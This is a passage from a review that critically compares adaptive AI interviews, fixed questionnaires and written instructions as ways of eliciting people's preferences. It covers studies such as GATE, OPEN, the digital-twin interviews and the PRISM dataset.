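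The results also depended on which model made the predictions. When Li and colleagues gave the same transcripts to GPT-4o, a later model, open-ended questions kept their lead for articles but fell behind for email addresses. One person had said that an address need not contain a full stop after the @, then accepted "user@domain.edu". Li and colleagues regard the first answer as noise that misled GPT-4o. But the two answers are compatible, because someone who thinks the full stop is optional would give both. GPT-4o may have taken the first answer to mean that a full stop was not allowed.

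### A written rule and a later judgement

In the email task, written instructions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. One participant wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk" but later accepted "user@domain.edu", which that rule would reject.

Li and colleagues suggest that people may lack a clear and complete understanding of their own preferences, especially in technical subjects. A simpler explanation is that this person already knew about .edu addresses but didn't think of them while writing. If so, their judgement was stable, but the question failed to elicit it. An adaptive interviewer might have asked about other address endings, but a fixed questionnaire could also have listed common ones to tick.

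People also overestimated how well they had covered their preferences in writing. On a seven-point scale, those who wrote about articles rated their coverage at 5.3 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For the bread situations, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

### The check for shifted preferences

GPT-4's questions might have changed people's judgements as well as revealing them. To check, Li and colleagues compared the share of people who said yes to each test case between those who had answered GPT-4's questions and those who had written instructions. The shares were similar, so the researchers concluded that the questions had not shifted people's preferences.

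This check could detect many people changing their answers in the same direction, but not changes that cancelled out. If five people out of 30 moved from yes to no and another five from no to yes, the share answering yes would stay the same even though a third of the group had changed their minds.

The groups were also small. For the articles, 30 people had written instructions and 92 had answered GPT-4's questions. With groups this small, the share of people giving a particular answer to an evenly divided case can differ between the groups by about 20 percentage points just from chance. A smaller shift would be detectable only if it affected many cases in the same way. Writing instructions may also change what people think, so a better comparison would include people who judged the cases without writing instructions or answering questions.

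Participants could look back at their earlier answers while they judged the test cases. The researchers told them to follow their intuition if it conflicted with those answers, but could not verify that they did. Anyone who tried to stay consistent with their earlier answers would have made the predictions look more accurate.

### Asking or adapting?

No participants in the GATE experiment answered a well-designed fixed questionnaire. Written instructions amount to a questionnaire with one open-ended question, and the person has to think of every relevant topic alone. The varied articles come closer to a fixed questionnaire because, although Li and colleagues describe this method as active learning, it cycled through 15 groups of articles regardless of people's answers. But the articles came from a collection of 160,000 news stories, and nobody had chosen them to make a good questionnaire.

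The experiment therefore tests asking people more questions against asking them fewer, more than it tests adaptive questions against fixed ones. Someone who answers open-ended questions for five minutes gets reminders of hobbies, news sources and dislikes that a person with a blank page might forget. A fixed list could supply the same reminders. To find out whether the follow-ups helped, the researchers could have collected GPT-4's most useful questions and put them to a new group in the same order. (Hour-long interviews raise the same problem.)

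Follow-up questions can also waste time. Li and colleagues repeated part of the article task with Mixtral, a model anyone can download and run, and found that it did about as well as GPT-4. But it tended to keep asking about the first interest a person mentioned. One participant said they loved post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as preparation for emergencies. A fixed list would have moved on to another subject after one question.

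### OPEN: a Bayesian model chooses the question

A language model told to ask an informative question doesn't normally calculate how informative the question is. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) therefore built OPEN, a system in which a Bayesian model chooses what to ask and GPT-4 puts it into words.

GPT-4 first lists ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. In the Bayesian model, each person has a weight for every feature, and the weights vary more between people for the features that GPT-4 ranked highly. Each question compares two options, each with two features. Ten features give 45 such options and 990 possible pairs, and the program picks the pair with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 then turns that pair into an ordinary question and invents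 an example article for each option.

The program tracks a person's likely weights by keeping a large set of imaginary readers. Suppose one reader scores option A at 2 and option B at 1, while another scores them at 0 and 1. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the first reader a 73% chance of picking A and the second a 27% chance. If both were equally likely to resemble Ruth beforehand and she picks A, the first now has a 73% chance of being the better match. The program then creates a new set of readers closer to the ones who fit her answers.

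Handa and colleagues ran five-minute sessions with 39 to 48 people per condition, then asked everyone to choose between real *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. They measured how much the accuracy of the predictions had improved and how quickly. Some conditions differed in only one part of the system:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the pairs | Predictions by the Bayesian model | Bayesian model, not GPT-4 |
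| Who made the predictions | Pairs chosen by the Bayesian model | Bayesian model, not GPT-4 |
| Whether GPT-4 worded the pairs | Pairs and predictions by the Bayesian model | With GPT-4's wording |
| Type of question | Predictions by GPT-4 | Open-ended questions, not pairs |

The first comparison is the most relevant because the topic, answer format and time limit were the same for both methods. Calculating which pair to ask about worked better than letting GPT-4 choose. But GPT-4 also saw the earlier answers when it chose, so both methods were adaptive. The researchers did not test a fixed list of pairs, which they could have chosen with the same Bayesian model before anyone answered.

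The complete system also did better than open-ended questions with predictions by GPT-4. But when GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions far outperformed both kinds of pair, so the Bayesian model's advantage came largely from how it used the answers. The model can't read free text, and nobody has shown how well it would do with open-ended answers. Similarly, in the Pep simulations, inference from the answers mattered more than the order of the questions.

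Wording made a large difference. Predictions were significantly worse when people had to interpret the features in each option without GPT-4's help, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused". Some people who were asked open-ended questions complained that GPT-4 repeated itself or ignored what they had said.

Handa and colleagues also had people rank the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted their choices of articles poorly, and the weights the program had learned from their answers predicted them better. Ruth may know that she cares about both science and politics without knowing how much more weight she gives politics. These results cover only news articles and, as in the Pep simulations, only features already on the list.

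### Interactive-reflective dialogue

GATE and OPEN are designed to find out what a person wants. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) presents a system for interactive-reflective dialogue alignment, a method that also encourages people to reconsider what they want. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) reports the same two studies in a shorter form.

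In the first study, 21 people watched a blue character move around a small grid divided into four orchards, one of which it owned. It could pick apples or collect rubbish, and people had to say whether it was behaving respectfully. The dialogue had four steps:

1. The program sorted more than 1,000 recorded episodes into groups and showed one from each group. The person judged whether the character was respectful and explained why.
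2. A language model guessed which considerations the person was using, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others, such as whether it stole apples. The person responded and could go back and explain the episodes again.
3. The program found a new episode about which the language model was especially uncertain, and asked the person to judge it.
4. The language model used the whole conversation to judge further episodes on the person's behalf.

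In the third step, the program measured uncertainty as one minus the gap between the model's probabilities for "respectful" and "disrespectful". Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.1.

The method combines adaptive questions, open-ended answers and exposure to recorded behaviour. In the second study, nine people used it to explain whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Participants in each study then judged a shared set of 50 cases. The researchers used 20 cases to test the predictions and the other 30 to train small neural networks for comparison.

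| Evidence behind the predictions | Respectful behaviour | Car crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Dialogue without the reflection | 59% | 53% |
| The person's own judgements of 30 cases | 59% | 79% |
| Everyone's judgements of 30 cases, pooled | 48% | 77% |

The first column shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of two accuracies, one on respectful cases and one on disrespectful cases. Guessing the same answer every time therefore scores 50%. The second column shows ordinary accuracy.

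Blair and colleagues attribute the gap between the top two rows to reflection. The gap was 9 percentage points in the first study, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 13, and 12 points in the second, with an interval of 4 to 27. But the second row did not come from a separate group. According to the 2024 version, the researchers took each person's session and used only the answers from before the reflection. The full dialogue therefore gave the language model more text from the same person. (The 2025 version describes the selection of examples slightly differently, and the two versions also name different language models.)

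Another problem is that people judged the 50 test cases after the reflection. If the reflection changed their idea of respect, their earlier answers would have become a worse guide to their later judgements, and the full dialogue would have gained an advantage by influencing the judgements it was used to predict. In interviews, several participants said that the model's suggestions had led them to reconsider or revise their definitions. A fair test would need a second group that explained the same number of episodes without any suggestions.

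The bottom half of the table comes closer to comparing interactive and fixed methods, since all the participants in a study judged the same cases. For the car crashes, the fixed cases did much better than the dialogue. At the average speed, 30 judgements took about seven minutes and gave 79% accuracy, while the dialogue took more than 18 minutes and gave 65%. Even the pooled judgements, which resemble a population baseline but include the person's own answers, did better than the dialogue.

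For respectful behaviour, the dialogue worked better than 30 judgements, even though it showed people only about four episodes. Participants mentioned 12 considerations, and only two people used the same set. Some considerations depended on the order of events, such as whether the character collected rubbish before it picked apples. A person can explain such a rule in a sentence, but a small network may need many examples to learn it. Participants agreed more about the car crashes, where eight of the nine considered the number of deaths and eight considered whether pedestrians were obeying traffic rules.

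These comparisons also changed the program that made the predictions. Blair and colleagues did not test a language model that had read the 30 judgements, which might have done better than the network. People also made those judgements after the dialogue, which may have made their answers more consistent. The study had only 30 participants, all from one university, and its results are better evidence that the best method depends on the task than that either method is better in general.

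### Newer models and a fixed set of choices

Later work has not settled whether follow-up questions from newer models are worth asking. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) and *TO-GATE* (2025) describe ways to train models to ask better questions, but both rely on simulated users. In GATE's tests, simulated users predicted reasonably well which methods would work best with people on the article and email address tasks, but not on the moral reasoning task.

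*Is That Clear?* (2026) involved people and used questions from GPT-5, a much newer model than GPT-4. But the researchers prepared the questions in advance and compared conversations with and without them, so the study again compared asking with not asking.

Unlike the GATE experiment, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) included fixed questions. The researchers gave 267 people the same 13 choices between two lotteries for money, then had them write instructions for an AI system that would choose on their behalf. People could see their earlier choices while they wrote. They then made 13 new choices, which the researchers used to test predictions by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's language model. One copy of the model was given only a person's first 13 choices, and another was given only their instructions. Participants had reason to take both tasks seriously, because the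 model's predictions could determine their bonus.

The copy that saw the choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the one that saw the instructions. The difference is statistically significant but is less than half a choice out of 13. Seeing two earlier choices was enough to match the accuracy achieved with the written instructions. Ellis and Huang found similar results with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

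Much of the gap comes from people's trouble writing instructions. When an AI system in the same situation wrote them, the predictions were about as accurate as those based on choices. The gap was largest for people whose choices were harder to reduce to a simple rule. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so standard economic theory predicts the same preference in both.

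The 13 choices had an advantage because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. Written instructions might do better if the AI system later had to choose a pension or a flight. Still, the 13 choices predicted later choices better than written instructions did, even though they were not adapted to anyone's answers. So when GATE beats written instructions, that result alone doesn't show that adaptive questions were the reason.

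The better method also varied by person. The model predicted about half the participants better from their choices, a quarter better from their instructions, and a quarter equally well from either. When Ellis and Huang let participants choose which copy of the model should act for them, the share who picked the more accurate one was not significantly above 50%. Letting people choose between the two methods would therefore not ensure that they got the one that worked better for them.

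## Long interviews compared with fixed questions

A five-minute session deals with one task, but an interview of an hour or two can range over a person's whole life. Researchers have tested whether a language model that reads the interview transcript can answer new questions as that person would. They call such a model a digital twin. If Ruth had an accurate twin, her assistant could consult it about a plumber's quote instead of interrupting her.

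As in the GATE experiment, the predictions may be good because of how much people say, not because of the follow-up questions. Two studies from 2026 include fixed questions on similar topics, which gives a better idea of what the follow-ups add.

### Two hours with each of a thousand people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The researchers recruited the participants to match the national mix of age, race, education and party. The interviewer followed a script from an earlier research project, which begins by asking for the person's life story, and added its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words.

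Participants then completed the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes and circumstances, filled out a personality questionnaire, and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated all of these. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 different information about each person and had it predict that person's answers to 150 of the survey questions. The 2026 version of the paper includes twins built from people's other survey answers, which the researchers had not planned when they registered the study.

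People do not always repeat their own answers, so Park and colleagues use their consistency as a benchmark. On average, participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. Dividing a twin's accuracy by this figure gives its retest-normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = accuracy of the prediction / agreement between the person's two answers

Suppose Ruth repeats eight of her ten answers after two weeks, and her twin correctly predicts seven of the original ones. The twin's accuracy is 70%, but its normalised accuracy is 7/8, or 87.5%. The adjustment is reasonable, because a twin shouldn't be penalised for failing to foresee that Ruth would change her mind. But it also raises the score of the population baseline, which uses no information about her. If the most common answers match six of Ruth's ten, the baseline's score rises from 60% to 75%.

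Another way to use the retest is to ask how much of the distance between the population baseline and the person's own consistency a twin covers:

(accuracy − baseline) / (retest agreement − baseline)

| Information used | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
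| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns follow from the first. An interview-based twin closes only half the gap between the baseline and the person's own retest agreement, even though its normalised accuracy is 87%. An earlier version of the paper, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, gave its main results in normalised form: 83% for interviews, 82% for surveys and 86% for both. Demographics alone reached 74% on the same scale. Retest agreement is not a strict ceiling, since a model that predicted people's usual answers, as in the kidney study, could exceed it.

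The interview-based and survey-based twins predicted people's answers equally well overall. The fixed questionnaire had an advantage, as Park and colleagues point out, because its questions came from the same survey as the questions whose answers were predicted. The survey-based twins did better on attitudes, while the interview-based twins did better on people's background, work, religion and well-being. Using both sources improved accuracy by about three percentage points, so each must contain information that the other lacks.

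A conventional statistical method that combines many simple decision rules reached 72.6% using only demographics and survey answers. Unlike the twins, it was trained on other participants' answers to the questions it was predicting. When such answers are available, an analyst with a fixed questionnaire can do about as well as a leading language model given both the questionnaire and a two-hour interview.

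Much of each transcript was also unnecessary for this purpose. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each one, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which preserved about three-quarters of the improvement over always guessing the most common answer. A 24-minute interview might do worse, because a random fifth of a two-hour transcript still touches on most of the subjects the full interview covered. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%, which suggests that accuracy depended more on the facts people mentioned than on how they talked.

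Although the researchers had removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview script, the transcripts still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, the survey asks whether a person has a supervisor at work. When a participant mentioned being a student, the twin could infer that she probably had no job, and so no supervisor.

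Every interview participant got adaptive follow-ups, so the study can't show what the follow-ups contributed. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this criticism in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* and ran an experiment that included a comparison group without adaptive follow-ups.

### The same subjects without follow-ups

The participants were fairly well-off homeowners who were asked about replacing windows and doors. The researchers randomly assigned people to speak to an AI interviewer or to answer fixed questions aloud on the same platform. After exclusions, 139 people had adaptive interviews and 154 had fixed ones. Professional interviewers questioned a separate group of 24.

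One question was for people who had recently replaced their windows or doors. The fixed version asked them to describe the whole process and listed points to include, such as what prompted the replacement, who was involved and which options they considered. The AI interviewer got the same points as an objective and chose what to ask next.

Afterwards, everyone reacted to material from a building-products company. They rated two mailed advertisements and two commercials on five statements each, and ranked two sets of three marketing claims. A language model from Google then predicted these reactions from each person's interview and other answers.

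| | Adaptive interview | Fixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time the person spoke | 8.1 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| Average number of words | 952 | 609 |
| Points covered about the purchase, out of 9 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| Different customer needs found in the whole group | 238 | 188 |
| Average error in predicting a rating from 1 to 5 | 1.03 points | 1.03 points |
| Pairs of claims put in the right order | 67% | 67% |

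(Deng and colleagues report the last two results on other scales, which convert directly into these.)

People said much more when asked follow-ups, but the predictions were equally good without them. With groups of this size, the study could have missed a small benefit. A rough calculation rules out a difference in rating accuracy of more than about a quarter of the standard deviation between people.

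Neither kind of interview helped much. Twins given only demographics were off by about 1.1 points on ratings and ordered 63–66% of the pairs correctly. The full twins also had the person's answers to four sets of rating scales, on matters such as price consciousness, so the interviews may not account for all of the small improvement.

To see where the predictions failed, Deng and colleagues had another language model read each person's explanation of their reaction and rate, from 0 to 4, how much of it traced back to the interview. For each extra point, the error in the predicted ratings was about 0.12 points lower. The error was about 0.34 points lower for each extra point in how closely the twin's explanation resembled the person's. This second result is less informative than it seems, because a twin that gives the same reasons as a person will usually arrive at a similar rating.

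The twins predicted ratings better when given the person's answer to a fixed question about a similar item, such as the other commercial. The 13 lottery choices had the same advantage over written instructions.

### Twenty-five dilemmas

In the window study, the adaptive interviewer asked more questions as well as different ones. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tried to separate the effects of these two differences by having the same people answer both adaptive and fixed follow-ups.

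Forty-six adults typed answers to ten open-ended questions. An AI interviewer worded the questions differently for each person, but they always covered the same ten subjects, including fears, stress, relationships and conflicts between values. After reading the answers, the interviewer asked three to five follow-up questions about anything that seemed unclear, inconsistent, emotional or characteristic of the person. The session took about an hour.

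Participants then answered 25 questions with no correct answer, most of them choices between three or four courses of action. One was about how to respond to a friend who keeps cancelling plans. Finally, 26 participants answered four fixed follow-up questions. For example, they had to name a rule they usually follow and describe a time when they broke it.

OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted people's answers to the dilemmas from different parts of their transcripts. Random guessing would score about 25%.

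| Information used | All 46 people | The 26 with both kinds of follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5, told nothing about the person | 39.2% | 36.5% |
| Ten core answers | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Core answers and adaptive follow-ups | 40.0% | 40.2% |
| Core answers and fixed follow-ups | – | 39.4% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% | 38.5% |

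Adaptive follow-ups had an advantage of 0.7 percentage points, or about a fifth of a question out of 25. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7 of a question in favour of fixed follow-ups to one question in favour of adaptive ones. GPT-5 predicted 12 people better from their adaptive answers and 14 better from their fixed ones.

For these 26 people, predictions from both kinds of transcript were worse than the population baseline. They were somewhat better than GPT-5's predictions with no information, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it was reversed in the first group of 20 people. On the seven questions with a five-point scale, the full transcript seemed to make predictions worse. GPT-5 came within one point of the person's answer 68% of the time with the transcript and 81% of the time without it. A second predictor, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, also did slightly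 worse with the full transcript than with no information.

The two kinds of follow-up were more closely matched than in earlier studies, but not exactly. The adaptive questions and answers were longer, with a median of 532 tokens (words or parts of words) against 368 for the fixed ones, which favours the adaptive side. But people answered the fixed questions after the dilemmas, which may have reminded them of relevant experiences and so favoured the fixed side. Earlier questions may also have influenced how people answered the dilemmas. Su and colleagues recommend repeating the test with equal amounts of text and a balanced order.

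The study had only 46 participants, 36 of them between 20 and 30. The results might differ for older people or for decisions about money or shopping. Still, the finding agrees with the window study and with the GATE experiment, in which open-ended questions matched but did not beat written instructions in the moral task.

### Why the transcripts did not help

A wrong prediction could mean that the person never mentioned anything relevant, or that GPT-5 overlooked or misinterpreted what they said. Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 run two audits to find out which, both on the 17 dilemmas that offered a choice of actions.

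In the first audit, Claude examined 453 wrong predictions. It saw the transcript, the person's real answer, and GPT-5's prediction and reasoning, then went through these steps:

1. Does the transcript contain evidence that distinguishes the person's choice from the other options? If not, the interview failed to collect what the predictor needed.
2. If it does, did GPT-5 cite that evidence? If not, it failed to find it.
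3. If GPT-5 cited relevant evidence, did it miss a connection between several parts of the interview, or did it draw the wrong conclusion from a single passage?

Claude found no distinguishing evidence in 85% of the errors. GPT-5 failed to find the evidence in 4%, failed to connect it in another 4% and reasoned badly from it in 7%. In the last group, GPT-5 often assumed that people would follow rules, avoid conflict or honour every obligation. For example, it predicted that participants would talk to the friend who cancels to repair the friendship, but they chose to withdraw or set a limit.

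Claude found related passages in 60% of the cases that make up the 85%, typically a general attitude that did not settle the dilemma. It found nothing related in the rest, which are about a third of all the errors. The instructions also told Claude to count evidence for GPT-5's wrong answer as no distinguishing evidence. So if Ruth had said she always gives friends another chance, then chose to drop the friend, the error would fall into the 85%.

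Knowing the outcome can also affect an auditor's judgement. When Claude examined 60 correct predictions in the same way, it reported relevant evidence for 63% of them, compared with 15% of the wrong ones. The rule about misleading evidence explains part of this gap, but hindsight may also explain part of it.

The second audit avoids this problem. Claude saw the transcript and the dilemma, but not the person's answer or any prediction. It judged all 782 combinations of person and dilemma and reported some relevant evidence in 52% of them, most of it weak. Only nine combinations included an explicit statement about the kind of situation in the dilemma.

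Where Claude found evidence, the option it favoured was the person's real choice 35% of the time, while the most common answer was right for 48% of the same combinations. GPT-5's accuracy was about the same whether the transcript contained relevant evidence (43%) or not (41%). These results support the researchers' explanation better than the 85% figure does, because they show that neither model could turn what people had said about themselves into accurate predictions.

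A second AI auditor, from OpenAI, put 90.5% of the errors in the first category. The two auditors agreed on 91% of the labels, but when one category is so large, they would often agree by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.58, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. No human checked the labels, and nobody knows how consistently people would apply the same steps.

### Personality types and decision policies

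The same transcripts were more useful for guessing people's results on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into 16 personality types. Participants reported their own type, or two if they were unsure, and GPT-5 made two guesses. It was right for 15 of the 46 people when it read only the core answers, and for 25 when it also read the adaptive follow-ups.

The adaptive questions may have had an advantage over the fixed ones here. Among the 26 people who answered both, GPT-5 identified the types of 11 from their core answers alone, 12 with the fixed follow-ups, and 17 with the adaptive ones. The researchers treat this five-person difference between adaptive and fixed follow-ups only as supporting evidence.

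Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews elicit traits but not decision policies, the rules a person uses to settle a particular trade-off. But the evidence about traits is mixed. On the Big Five, a widely used personality inventory, the adaptive follow-ups only raised GPT-5's accuracy in classing people as high or low on each trait from 60% to 62%.

The evidence about decision policies has a larger gap. Su and colleagues did not report asking anyone the same dilemmas twice, so we cannot tell how good a score of 40% is. A predictor that gets 40% right has a normalised accuracy of 50% if people would repeat 80% of their answers, but 89% if they would repeat only 45%. In the second case, a better interview could hardly improve the score.

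Some evidence suggests that the answers were unstable. Five pairs of questions each posed the same trade-off, such as privacy against usefulness, in two different ways. Participants took the same side in both questions only 33% of the time, compared with about 29% for someone picking options at random. The two versions had different details, so this was not a retest, and people may have had reasons to treat them differently. The interviewer may have failed to find participants' decision policies, as the measurement view would suggest, or there may have been few general policies to find, as the construction view would predict. Repeating the identical dilemmas two weeks later would help to decide between these explanations.

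### Matching the questions to the prediction

A two-hour interview improved predictions by ten percentage points in one study, while a one-hour interview improved them by almost nothing in another. The studies used different people, scripts and models, but the most likely reason for the gap is that they tried to predict different things. People talking about their lives mention their religion, job and family, which the General Social Survey also covers, but they rarely mention how they would treat a friend who cancels for the third time.

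The games in the study by Park and colleagues support this explanation. Participants made decisions such as how much money to share with someone else or contribute to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.28 for the interview-based twins, 0.27 for twins given only demographics, and 0.28 for assuming that everyone would make the average choice. Participants' own decisions differed by only 0.21 after two weeks, so the choices were not especially unstable. Part of the problem was that the twins acted more like people maximising their earnings than the participants did.

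Fixed questionnaires can fail in the same way. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) studied twins built from extensive surveys of individuals. According to Deng and colleagues, these twins were no more accurate than twins built from demographics alone across 19 pre-registered studies. Park and colleagues' survey-based twins did much better, but they had to predict answers to other questions from the same survey.

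Park and colleagues also repeated one of Peng's tests of whether a twin resembles its own person more than people in general. They compared each twin's survey answers with the real person's and with those of a model given no information about the person. Twins given only demographics agreed with that model 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. With the interview and survey added, they agreed with the model 64% of the time and with the person 73%. So detailed information can make a twin more individual, at least on subjects that the information covers.

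Su and colleagues suggest asking about situations that closely resemble the decisions to be predicted, and about what people have done instead of what they believe in. Their fixed follow-up questions were a step in this direction and did not improve accuracy, but they were still quite general. For Ruth, a closer question would be "The last time a plumber quoted more than you expected, what did you do?" But the more closely the questions resemble the decisions to be predicted, the less an interviewer is needed. A fixed questionnaire that gave Ruth ten sample quotes to accept or reject would work well.

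Good predictions for individuals also do not guarantee a good picture of a group. Even with both the interview and the survey, the twins' answers varied less than those of the people they represented, with a standard deviation 13% too small. The twins' attitudes were also more closely tied to ideology, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 among the people. A poll of the twins would therefore overstate how politically divided the public is.

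### Discovering what people care about

Adaptive interviews have a clearer advantage for finding out what matters to people. In the window study, a customer need was a benefit that someone wanted, such as confidence that a professional would install the windows well. The researchers used a language model to extract these needs from the transcripts, then grouped similar ones, leaving 252. Adaptive interviews revealed 238 of them, and fixed questions revealed 188. The 24 interviews by professionals revealed 109, about the same as an average set of 24 AI interviews (112) and well above 24 sessions of fixed questions (76). Each need cost $19 to find with the AI interviewer, $27 with fixed questions and $36 with professionals.

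These counts probably exaggerate the number of separate needs. The ten most frequent include affordable replacement options, a cost-effective solution, cost-efficient replacements and assurance of cost-effectiveness, which look like four wordings of one need. People who talk for twice as long will express the same wish in more ways, so some of the extra needs may be repeats.

The fixed questions could also have been better. One asked people to cover about eight points in a single spoken answer, and it is easy to forget two of those points. A questionnaire that asked about each point separately might have covered nearly as many as the AI interviewer did. The interviewer would still have an advantage on points missing from the questionnaire.

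According to Deng and colleagues, Chopra and Haaland's *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI* found that AI interviews uncovered themes and ways of thinking that a fixed set of open-ended questions missed. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2026) also compared AI-led interviews with fixed surveys in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. Su and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that AI follow-up questions improve the quality and coverage of answers, but note that neither paper shows that they improve prediction.

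Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, mention that Chopra and Haaland's interviews predicted what individuals did six months later. This is a demanding test of validity, and it shows that the interviews contained lasting information about people. We would also need to know how well answers to the fixed questions predicted the same behaviour before crediting the follow-up questions.

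Wuttke and colleagues had 571 people in Germany discuss migration with an AI interviewer and then answer all the migration questions from a major German election survey. Groups with similar survey scores sometimes thought about migration in very different ways. The researchers illustrate this with three imaginary people who are equally opposed to immigration. One worries about housing after struggling to find a flat, another likes his immigrant colleagues but distinguishes "sustainable" from "excessive" immigration, and the third has absorbed the view from her family without thinking much about it.

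The survey questions had set answers, so this study mainly shows the value of letting people use their own words. A fixed open-ended question, such as "Why do you think that?", might have revealed many of the same differences. But the result explains how an interview can provide more information without improving predictions. The three people gave the same scores for different reasons, so their reasons do not help predict the scores, but they matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to build more flats or restrict immigration.

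### What respondents thought of the interviews

People did not seem to mind the extra questions. In the window study, they rated their enjoyment at 5.65 out of 7 with the AI interviewer and 5.59 with fixed questions, and were about equally comfortable with both. They paused more when talking to the AI, perhaps because they were thinking or getting used to it. According to a program that analysed their voices, those who spoke to a professional sounded more positive, energetic and assertive than either other group.

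However, AI models do not automatically interview well. Before their main study, Wuttke and colleagues tried replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5. Given the same instructions, GPT-5 lost focus and asked so many follow-ups that the interviews became too long, so the researchers went back to GPT-4o. In another early test, the voice interviewer interrupted people who were still thinking.

In the main study, people who completed the AI interview rated it at least as highly as the ordinary survey, whether they had talked or typed. Completion rates varied with whether people had to talk, had to type or could choose. The ratings exclude people who gave up, who may have liked the interview least.

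## Survey answers compared with judgements made while using AI

Even in a two-hour interview, interviewers usually ask people what they want without showing them what a system does. If some preferences appear only after people see what it does, interviews and questionnaires will both miss them. Ruth, for example, turned down the daily digest until she had used one.

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) argue that people recognise many of their values when a system's behaviour clashes with them. They asked 12 people who used language models for research to keep a diary of replies that didn't fit the situation. In workshops two weeks later, the participants worked out which values had been at risk, such as research integrity and sustainability. They had experienced the problems mostly as unexpected replies or failed tasks rather than as abstract ethical violations.

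But most researchers would probably have ticked "research integrity" on a list. The diaries suggest that using AI reminds people of their values. Testing the stronger claim, that only using AI can reveal those values, requires having the same people answer a survey first and then judge real outputs.

### How PRISM linked a survey to live ratings

PRISM is a public dataset designed for this kind of comparison. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through a site for paid online studies. Each participant went through three steps:

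1. They used a slider from 0 to 100 to show how far they agreed with eight statements, such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses".
2. They held about six conversations, some on any subject, some on their values and some on a controversial topic. Up to four of 21 language models answered their first message, and they rated each reply from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The program recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them.
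3. After each conversation, they scored their favourite first reply on seven of the eight attributes from the survey, and said how much each attribute had influenced their choice.

An identification number links all of a person's answers, so a researcher can check whether people who said creativity mattered to them later favoured creative replies.

Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the survey answers and the attribute scores from the conversations. They suggest several reasons. People may find it hard to say what they want in general, or may give answers they think the researchers want. Someone who cares about safety may have talked only about recipes, or may have found none of the replies safe. Another person might enjoy arguing with a provocative model for one conversation without wanting all AI systems to behave that way.

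The survey was also unlikely to distinguish between people on some attributes. The average importance was about 89 for factual replies and 90 for helpful ones, so most people gave similar answers. They disagreed much more about whether an AI system should reflect their own values, which had an average importance of 54.

### What the ratings rewarded

Scores for the reasons behind a choice are still self-reports. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, instead analysed the ratings that 1,396 of the participants gave to 29,347 first replies. They compared only replies to the same message from the same person, so the results don't depend on how generously each person rated. They estimated how many rating points each feature of a reply was worth, holding constant its other features, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen.

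| Feature of the reply | In the survey? | Rating points for one standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.6 |
| Relevance to the message | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.7 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | No | −2.1 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.9 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.6 |
| Cautions and caveats | Yes, as safety | +0.05 |

Length mattered most, even though the PRISM researchers had told the models to write about 50 words to keep it from affecting the ratings. Half the replies had 57 words or fewer, so a preference for longer replies here might mean choosing 80 words over 40. Someone with that preference could still dislike a two-page answer.

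In a planned analysis, Chen and colleagues tested whether people's survey priorities predicted what they rewarded. When a person ranked an attribute one standard deviation higher, the corresponding text feature was worth only 0.09 more points to them on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

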